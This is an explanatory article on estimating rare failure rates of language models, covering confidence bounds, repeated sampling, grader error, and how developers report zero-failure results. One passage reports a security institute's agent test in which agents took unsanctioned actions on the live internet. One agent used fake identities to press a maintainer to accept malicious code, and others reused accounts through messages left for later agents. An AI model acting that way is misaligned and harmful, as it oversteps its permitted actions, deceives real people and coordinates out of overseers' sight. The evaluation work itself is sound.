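# Estimating how often a stochastic model misbehaves when failures are rare and evaluation runs are few

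## What does it mean for a model to misbehave at a certain rate?

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics for probabilities too small to measure by simple counting. Engineers use it to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail in an earthquake, or an aircraft in turbulence, and *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) introduces the field with these examples. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, because deployed models process far more queries than safety tests cover. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a test before release typically covers hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly be absent from the test but appear on the first day of use.

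### How the same input can end well or badly

A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draws vary, the same question can get different answers. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory yields one fixed answer per question. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0.

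An agent is a language model whose output can include commands. Other software carries out these commands, such as editing a file or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model as text. Because the model samples its tokens randomly, an unlucky token early on can lead to a different command, and so to a different situation from then on.

A run, or trajectory, is one complete sampled sequence of outputs or actions, from a starting input to its end. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability of a run by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 make a sequence with probability 0.0045. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all harmful sequences, but there are too many to list, so one has to estimate the total by sampling. GPT-2 Small, a tiny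 model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

A failure is one occurrence of the undesired behaviour, and it needs a yes-or-no definition. Sometimes that is easy, as in Yang and colleagues' example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. When the behaviour is vaguer, someone has to decide what counts, and a grader (a person or another model) has to apply that decision. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a grader model that scores answers for harmfulness at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the same answers would have given a rate at least as high.

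Their experiment shows how much a single answer can miss. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around safety training). With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% with one answer per request, but reached 63.9% with 10,000.

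### Which input arrives, and which output follows

A failure rate is the probability of a failure per stated unit, such as a response, a run or a step, when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. The definition includes the input distribution because both the input and the output the model samples for it are random.

Two booking assistants can fail at the same rate in different ways. Suppose each receives 10,000 different requests, all equally often, and fails on average once in 10,000 responses. A *brittle* assistant fails every time on one particular request and never on the others. A *leaky* one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any request. If a customer sends the brittle assistant its one bad request, every retry will fail too, but the operator can fix the problem by blocking that request. With the leaky assistant, a retry will almost always succeed, but the operator has no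 particular request to block.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with the law of total variance. The total variance of a test score is the variance from the choice of questions plus the variance from sampling the answers. For a pass-or-fail score with failure rate p, the total is p(1 − p), here about 0.0001. The brittle assistant's variance comes entirely from the questions, and the leaky one's entirely from the answers. Rerunning the same questions reduces only the variance from the answers, so a tester who does this keeps learning about the leaky assistant but learns nothing more about the brittle one after the first pass.

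Real models are some of each. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests, without any adversarial intent, the probability of a harmful answer often moved by several orders of magnitude. For one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they put the rate of the model Phi-4 at about one in a million; for the worst of 25 rewordings they put it at 19%. (The low figure is a reweighted estimate that 10,000 direct samples could not have checked. The high one is easy to check, and direct sampling did yield harmful answers sooner on the rewordings that they had rated worst.)

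Published rates differ in whether the inputs, the outputs or both are random, so they can't be compared without knowing which. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) fixes the model at temperature 0 and draws random inputs, so its rate is a share of inputs. Yang and colleagues fix the input and study random outputs. Jones and colleagues consider both. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour, then ask how that probability varies across queries.

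### Per run, per action, per step

The unit counted, whether runs or actions, matters as much as the inputs do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cyber security challenge with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press the maintainer for approval.

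If a failure is a run with at least one unsanctioned action, the rate is 10 in 122, or 8.2% per run. If each unsanctioned action is a failure, there were 19 in 122 runs, or 0.16 per run, which is an average count, not a probability. A rate per action would divide 19 by the total number of actions, sanctioned or not, and would be far lower than 8.2% because each agent works through many steps. All three are valid, but someone deciding whether to start another run wants the first, provided that the run is like AISI's. The pooled 8.2% depends heavily on the mix of models tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs.

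AISI also notes that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The tenth action in such a line is much less surprising than the first.

Long runs therefore need terms that describe when failures happen. The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. A safe mode is a set of states or behaviours in which the system tends to stay and in which no failure occurs. For a coding agent, it might be working only on the files assigned to it. The first-passage time is the number of steps until the system first leaves the safe mode, which it can do without failing. For example, an agent that opens a password file it doesn't need may have left the safe mode, but may still return to its task without doing any damage. In engineering, the first-passage problem is the related problem of determining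 whether a quantity crosses its danger threshold within a given time. Beck and Zuev note that it has no analytical solution even for the simplest oscillator under random forcing. For now, we consider only whether a run fails, and leave how hazards accumulate over a long run for later.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. One run passes with probability 1 − p, two runs both pass with probability (1 − p)^2, and N runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is the rest:

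1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 10^-6 and a million runs, (1 − p)^N is about 1/e, or 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Many people expect it to be close to certain, because the expected number of failures, Np, is exactly 1. The two figures are consistent because there is a 37% chance of no failure, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more, which average out at one. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote and approximate the probability by Np, which gives 1, but that approximation is only good while Np is well below 1. At ten million runs, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995%. At a thousand runs, a respectable size for an evaluation, it is 0.1%, so the evaluation will find no failures 999 times in 1,000.

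If the queries differ, each has its own elicitation probability p_i, and Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). This assumes one sampled answer for each query. Testers often sample the same query many times, and then the brittle and the leaky assistant part ways. Both have a rate of 1 in 10,000, and each test below uses 10,000 responses:

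| Test | Chance of seeing a failure, brittle | Chance of seeing a failure, leaky |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests drawn at random, one response each | 63% | 63% |
| 100 requests drawn at random, 100 responses each | 1% | 63% |
| One request drawn at random, 10,000 responses | 0.01% | 63% |

The formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never failed. A uniform error rate would not explain most of the jump from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same grader found failures for only 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B, which caps that rate at about 2 in 100,000. But the grader might err more on one model's prose than on another's, and Angell and colleagues accept that such graders are fallible.

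The runs must also be independent for (1 − p)^N to give the chance that all N pass. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so those runs were not independent.

### Why counting is expensive

The obvious way to measure p is direct sampling: draw N independent runs from the unmodified system, count the failures and divide by N. Each run contributes a 1 or a 0 with variance p(1 − p), so the average over N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. The square root of that is the typical error. Dividing by p gives the error as a fraction of the thing being measured:

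relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p

Np is the expected number of failures, so the relative error depends almost entirely on how many failures one sees, whatever the number of runs. An error of 10% needs about 100 failures, which takes about 10,000 runs at p = 10^-2 and a hundred million at p = 10^-6, nearly all of which end safely. Beck and Zuev give the required number of runs as N = 1/(p × error²). *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, sets a stricter requirement, that the estimate fall within a chosen fraction of the truth with a chosen confidence. For an error within 10% at 95% confidence, its formula gives about two billion runs at p = 10^-6, but the formula is cautious, and a normal approximation gives roughly 400 million.

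Even a tiny absolute error in the estimate of p matters when the model handles many queries. If p is one in a million and the test finds no failures, the estimate is off by only 0.000001. But at a billion queries a day, a rate of 10^-6 produces a thousand failures a day, while a rate of 10^-10 produces one every ten days. A sample of a few thousand runs will almost certainly contain no failures in either case. Wu and Hilton similarly object that the sample average cannot distinguish 10^-10 from 10^-20.

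Direct sampling needs only independent runs and a grader, and its accuracy does not depend on how complicated the system is or how the failures are distributed among the possible runs. Every method that uses fewer runs gives up some of that robustness or produces less than a full estimate.

A less ambitious goal than estimating the rate p is to put an upper bound on it, based on how many failures were observed, even if there were none. This needs no new assumptions, but the bound is loose when there are only a few runs and none of them failed.

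Another approach is to sample differently. Importance sampling draws from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration; Angell and colleagues report matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Splitting keeps the original model but copies partial runs that seem to be heading for failure, and keeps track of the copies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, with signals from inside the model to identify which unfinished answers seem more likely to fail. Keeping track of the copies is essential because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions, finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. In the settings that *Safe Start* describes, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/p,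 so going from a failure rate of one in a million to one in a billion takes about 1.5 times as many samples instead of 1,000 times as many. Those settings have a mathematical structure that language models do not obviously share.

Alternatively, one can extrapolate by measuring something common enough to observe, finding how it changes with scale, and extending the pattern to the scale of deployment. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The prediction takes little compute, but it is reliable only if the pattern holds at scales nobody has measured.

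## What do few or no observed failures prove?

When an evaluation finds no failures, the observed failure rate is zero, but many true rates above zero would often have produced the same result. An upper confidence bound marks the rate above which seeing no failures would be unlikely. A tester needs only the number of runs and the assumption that they were independent to calculate it.

### The bound after a clean record

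The chance of passing all n runs, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the failure rate p grows. The tester first decides how improbable a clean record must be before a rate counts as ruled out. The usual choice is 5%, and the bound is the rate at which a clean record has exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above this bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When n is large, the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the best-known discussion of the rule in 1983, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained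 it to surgeons who were claiming series of operations without a death or even a complication. They recommend it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, while at 10 patients they give 30% and 26%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that a target requires, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). A bound of 1% requires 299 clean runs, 0.1% requires 2,995, and one in a million requires 2,995,731. To pass reliably, a model needs a true failure rate well below the target. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. Even at one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

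The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each computed such a bound from a fixed number of independent runs, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rates. This does not mean that a particular model's true rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, includes the same caveat.

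The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a developer tests in batches of 300 runs and publishes the first clean batch, with its bound of just under 1%. If the true rate is 1%, each batch has a 4.9% chance of being clean, so the developer has a 63% chance of publishing a wrong bound within 20 batches, instead of at most 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that a tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential procedure.

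Setting several bounds at once also requires more runs. Among ten separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 50%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5% error allowance among the bounds, which leaves 0.5% for each of ten. The number of failure-free runs needed to bound a failure rate at 0.1% then rises from 2,995 to 5,296. The increase is mild because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of bounds.

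### How often an unsafe model passes

We can also assume a failure rate and calculate how often a model with that rate would show no failures during testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this probability false certification and calculates it for existing safety test suites. The table covers three of those suites and a hypothetical larger one, assuming one independent response per prompt.

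| Prompts, all clean | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean record at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench) | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would pass the 313-prompt suite 73.1% of the time. But seven of the eight suites that Kaur examines have the 299 prompts needed to test for a failure rate of 1%. These figures depend only on the size of each suite, not on what it tests. SafetyBench, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score would bound the rate of wrong choices, not the rate of harmful answers.

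Kaur also calculates how much a record with no failures should change someone's belief about the failure rate. The calculation compares two candidate rates, one half the other, by dividing the probability of the result under the higher rate by its probability under the lower. For 520 prompts with no failures and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, that probability would be 7%.

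The effect of a single failure among the 520 prompts depends on the rates being compared. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the expected number of failures is about five or about three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. Kaur emphasises that a clean record at these rates carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both results favour the safer model. One reproduced failure is enough to show that the model can produce the harmful output, whereas a clean record of any length can't show that it never will.

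The amount of evidence needed for a decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. This regulator needs 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials. Even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

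A trial run by a skilled attacker can be more informative than a prompt from a fixed list. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign (a sustained attempt to provoke harmful behaviour) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If unsafe models misbehave on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no misbehaviour to lower the odds as much. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To use such figures, a tester has to measure how often the campaign succeeds against models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A hundred attempts by an attacker who learns from each one still count as a single trial.

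Red-teamers may also find few or no failures because they tested the wrong areas. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the area of risk named in the red-teamers' instructions affected how much harm they elicited about as much as the choice of target model did. A report of few harms in one area therefore partly reflects what the developer asked people to try, whether or not the test resembles real use.

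### A thousand prompts or a hundred thousand

Angell and colleagues drew more than three million answers from a single small model, but these were repeated answers to only 313 requests, so the total doesn't necessarily mean that Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials is low.

Suppose one in every 10,000 prompts is bad, as with the first booking assistant. A tester who can collect 100,000 responses might draw 1,000 prompts at random and sample each 100 times. That test has a 9.5% chance of including at least one bad prompt (1 − 0.9999^1,000). If the tester instead draws 100,000 different prompts and samples each once, the chance is above 99.99% (1 − 0.9999^100,000).

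The tester who repeats prompts will probably see no failures in 100,000 responses. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.003%, less than a third of the true rate of 0.01%. This supposed 95% bound is wrong 90.5% of the time. The tester should instead treat each prompt as one trial, which fails if any of its 100 responses does. With 1,000 independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of prompts that would produce a failure within 100 responses. The failure rate per response cannot be higher than that share, so 0.3% bounds it as well.

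If testing a new prompt takes no more resources than repeating an old one, repeats never give a better chance of finding a first failure than new prompts do. If p is a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that m responses to one random prompt are all safe is the average of (1 − p)^m across prompts. With one response to each of m random prompts, the probability is (the average of 1 − p)^m, which is never larger. The two are equal only if every prompt has the same p or m is 1. Repeats are still useful for measuring a particular prompt's p.

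Real models usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle such cases with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, the effective sample size is 100,000 if ρ is 0, about 9,200 if ρ is 0.1, and 1,000 if ρ is 1. If every response was safe, the tester cannot estimate ρ from the data because the responses do not vary. The tester can instead take ρ from other tests or use the number of prompts as the sample size.

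Different prompts can also be correlated, for example when a suite contains many variations on a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur treats such numbers as rough guides and recommends using a statistical model of the correlation to calculate the bound itself.

### When a few failures occur

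The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests that do find failures. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability, and the lower bound is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. (A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% at each end.) *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to accept or reject control software whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. It computes the upper bound as a quantile of the beta distribution, a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For k = 0, this again gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

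When n is large and failures are rare, the upper bounds are approximately these:

| Observed failures | 95% upper bound | Upper bound divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | – |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 2.1 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.7 |
| 100 | 118/n | 1.2 |

After a single failure in n runs, the lower bound on the failure rate is about 0.05/n, so the plausible rates span a factor of about 90. One failure therefore shows that the model can fail but gives only a very imprecise estimate of how often.

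Many textbooks teach the simpler Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) around the observed rate r. GS and colleagues reject it for safety work because it is unreliable for rates near zero. After a clean record, its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. After one failure in 1,000 runs, it extends from −0.1% to 0.3%, whereas the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 0.003% to 0.56%. But Clopper–Pearson is cautious, containing the true rate at least 95% of the time and often more.

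The method gives only loose upper bounds for AISI's cyber security test because the test had few runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, which gives an upper bound of 13% on its rate. The five models that took none had 44 runs in total. If AISI split these evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without unsanctioned actions give an upper bound of 28%. A model with Mythos 5's rate of 21% would have about a 12% chance of taking no such actions in nine runs. Even these figures assume that the runs were independent, which AISI's were not.

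Kaur gives an example in which the number of failures is clear but the unit is not. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a harmful response to four of 328 held-out prompts, which gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. Users would care about the rate per response, since they receive responses, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, so if each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the observed rate per response could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%.

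### What a prior adds

None of these bounds takes account of what the tester already believed. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the data to give a posterior distribution. A common choice of prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which acts like a record of a failures in a + b earlier runs. After n clean runs, the posterior has parameters a and b + n. Its mean, which is also the probability that the next run fails, is

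a/(a + b + n)

Clean runs increase only the denominator of the estimate. The numerator comes entirely from the prior, so halving *a* roughly halves the estimate, however many clean runs there are.

After 520 clean runs, a uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an estimate of 1 in 522, or 0.19%. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard way to express ignorance, gives about half that. A tester who was already fairly sure that the rate was around one in a million might use a prior with a = 1 and b = 999,999. The same 520 runs would lower this tester's estimate by only 0.05% of its value. The estimate from the uniform prior would then be more than 1,900 times as high as this tester's, even though both use the same evidence. After three million clean runs, it would be 1.3 times as high.

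Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that testers should choose the prior openly, using whatever they know. They object that a uniform prior puts half its weight on risks above 50%, which no doctor would believe. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, Winkler and colleagues estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022%, with a 95% probability that it is below 0.11%. For a new language model, the natural choice is a prior centred on its predecessor's failure rate. The resulting estimate is only as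 reliable as the assumption that the two models behave alike, which the evaluation is often meant to check.

Winkler and colleagues also show how a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. Taking the test's observed false-positive rate of zero at face value implies that she certainly had it. Using the upper bound from the rule of three instead lowers her probability of having it to about 2%. With the mean of their own posterior, one false positive in 14,000, it is 5%. Because the upper bound is a pessimistic estimate of the test's false-positive rate, it gives an optimistic estimate of the child's risk.

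### When the grader is wrong

A grader used to find rare failures is like that screening test. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a real failure, and its false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless run.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10^-5, s is 0.9 and f is 10^-3. A million runs contain about ten failures, of which the grader flags nine. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless runs. Only nine of the 1,009 flags are real, so counting every flag as a failure would make the estimated failure rate about 100 times too high. The false positives affect the estimate far more than the missed failure does. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, found the same for the newborn's test. Raising the false-positive rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cut the probability of disease after a positive result from 100% to 4.9%. Lowering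 the sensitivity from 100% to 90% then reduced it only to 4.5%.

If the tester knows s and f, the true rate follows from the share of runs flagged, q. Flags come from real failures and from harmless runs, so q = sp + f(1 − p), and therefore

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example, q is 0.00100899, and the formula returns exactly the true rate of 10^-5, or ten per million. In real samples of a million runs, the number of flags would vary around 1,009 by about 32, which moves the corrected estimate by about 35 per million. The estimate would be negative in roughly four samples out of ten.

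Even with unlimited runs, the correction would require a very precise value of f. If f is 0.00100 but the tester believes it is 0.00101, that 1% error lowers the estimate from ten per million to slightly below zero. To measure f to within 1%, the tester would need about 10,000 false positives, which means grading about ten million runs already known to be harmless. The formula works well when p is much larger than f, but it becomes unreliable when p is so small that the uncertainty in q or f is as large as sp. It is also unreliable when s is close to f, because the grader then flags harmful and harmless runs almost equally often.

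For failures this rare, it is usually better to have people check every flagged run. A thousand flags are manageable, and if the reviewers confirm nine failures, dividing by the grader's sensitivity, s = 0.9, recovers the ten. Reviewers can't find the failures the grader missed by checking flags, so the tester has to measure s separately, on known failures. If the reviewers confirm none, and they never dismiss a real failure, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 3/(sn), which is 6/n at a sensitivity of 0.5. Sensitivity matters most for new kinds of failure, but it is also hardest to establish for them because they may not resemble the failures used to test the grader.

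### How developers report zero

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) includes an audit of how eight AI developers reported reassuring results in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Singh selected one claim per developer, preferring the earliest document with a zero or near-zero result and a count. Many of the tests measured dangerous capabilities, so the bad outcome was the model succeeding at a task.

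Three of the eight claims included a count. OpenAI reported that o3-mini succeeded in none of ten attempts at a task involving AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate at that task is 26%. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges. If the challenges are a random sample of some larger set, the upper bounds on the share of challenges solved are 53% and 21%. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each challenge, and Google DeepMind allowed between 5 and 30, depending on difficulty. Singh warns against treating such counts as interchangeable with independent runs.

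For Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, the selected claim gave no denominator. Microsoft's technical report for Phi-4-Mini, for instance, lists a 0% defect rate for self-harm. That could mean no failures in 20 responses, which bounds the rate at 14%, or none in 20,000, which bounds it at 0.015%. If Microsoft rounded to whole percentages, it could also mean four failures in 1,000. A reader cannot calculate a bound without both k and n, and the published figure gives neither. For the eighth developer, Mistral, Singh found no qualifying document among 50 news posts.

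Singh picked one claim per developer, so the audit does not show how common such reporting is, and a developer may give the missing denominator elsewhere. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures had a similar result. Only one of the reported measures included exact numbers of both harmful results and trials, and none of the documents gave the correlation between trials. Kaur proposes that developers publish these figures for every category of harm, along with the unit counted, the number of responses per prompt and the resulting upper bound. Developers have all of this as soon as the evaluation ends, except the correlation, which may need a separate test.

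## What does the theory of barrier crossing say about leaving a safe mode?

Counting failures can bound a failure rate, but it doesn't show why one prompt fails a thousand times as often as another, or what a lower sampling temperature would do. Nineteenth-century chemists faced a similar puzzle when they tried to explain why a little heat speeds up a reaction so much. They answered that molecules sit in stable arrangements and leave them only when random jostling is strong enough. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) traces the resulting formula from van 't Hoff and Arrhenius to the first full proof in 2004. A safe mode resembles a stable arrangement, and the randomness in sampling plays the role of the jostling. Some of the theory applies exactly to language models, but most of it applies only by analogy.

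### A ball between two valleys

Picture a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. Friction is so strong that the ball has no momentum, so without noise it would creep downhill and stop at the nearest valley floor. Noise adds a small random push at every instant. Most pushes cancel out, but occasionally enough of them point the same way to carry the ball over the ridge. Physicists call the valleys wells. If one well is the safe mode, the ridge is the barrier that the system must cross to leave it. The ball's movement follows the equation

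dx = −E′(x) dt + √(2T) dW

where x is the ball's position, E(x) is the height of the landscape there and E′(x) is its slope. In a short time dt, the ball moves downhill by the slope times dt, and the noise term √(2T) dW shifts it by a random amount with variance 2T dt. T, the temperature, sets the strength of the noise. Kramers' formula gives the rate at which the ball crosses to the other well:

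k = (ω₀ω_b / 2π) exp(−ΔE/T)

Here k is the probability of crossing per unit of time, so the average wait is 1/k. ΔE is the height of the barrier above the valley floor. ω₀ is the square root of the landscape's curvature (its second derivative) at the floor, and ω_b is the square root of the absolute value of the curvature at the top of the barrier.

The exponential comes from how much time the ball spends at each position. In the long run, that time is proportional to exp(−E(x)/T), the Boltzmann distribution, so the ball is exp(−ΔE/T) times as likely to be at the top as at the floor. The curvatures correct for shape, because the ball stays longer in a valley with a wide floor, and on a flat ridge it drifts for longer and often turns back.

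*Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (Kim, 2026) uses the landscape E(x) = (x² − 1)². Its valley floors are at x = −1 and x = 1, with height 0, and its ridge is at x = 0, with height 1, so ΔE = 1. The curvature is 12x² − 4, which is 8 at the floors and −4 at the ridge, so ω₀ = 2.83 and ω_b = 2. The factor in front of the exponential is then 0.90.

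| T | Escape rate k | Average wait 1/k | Fall in k if the barrier is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.1 × 10^-3 | 165 | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 4.1 × 10^-5 | 24,500 | 2.7 times |
| 0.05 | 1.9 × 10^-9 | 540 million | 7.4 times |

Halving the noise from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the wait 22,000 times as long. The formula is accurate here. Kim simulated the ball at temperatures from 0.22 to 0.5, where the noise is rather strong for the theory, and found rates between 0.81 and 1.30 times the predicted ones. *Diagonal Frog meets ADI* (2026), a paper on numerical methods, solved the equations for landscapes of the same shape and came within 10% of Kramers' rate, with closer agreement as the barrier rose.

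The barrier height is much harder to get right because it is in the exponent. At T = 0.05, measuring it as 1.1 instead of 1 underestimates the rate by a factor of e², or 7.4, whereas a 10% error in either ω changes the rate by only 10%. Getting the rate right to within a factor of two requires knowing the barrier to within 3.5%. Two systems whose rates differ a thousandfold at this temperature may have barriers that differ by only about a third.

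### Why it doesn't matter how long the ball has waited

In Kim's landscape, the ball's position becomes almost independent of where it started within about 1/ω₀², an eighth of a time unit. At T = 0.1, the ball then stays in the well for 24,500 units on average. The hazard is therefore constant, meaning that the ball's chance of crossing in the next unit is the same whether it has been in the well for ten units or ten thousand.

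Berglund sketches the argument by dividing time into blocks long enough for the ball to settle. In each block, the ball has the same small probability p of escaping, however long it has already stayed. The number of blocks until it escapes therefore has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. When the blocks are short compared with the average wait, the distribution of the wait is approximately exponential, and the probability that the ball is still in the well at time t is exp(−kt), where 1/k is the average wait. About 10% of balls leave within the first tenth of the average wait, 37% remain after the full average wait, and 5% remain after three times as long.

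The result can be exact for systems that move in discrete steps, as language models do when they generate text. If many copies of a system start in a well, the states of those that have not yet left eventually settle into a fixed distribution, called the quasi-stationary distribution. *The parallel replica method for simulating long trajectories of Markov chains* (2014) states that if a system starts from this distribution, its exit time is geometrically distributed and independent of where it exits.

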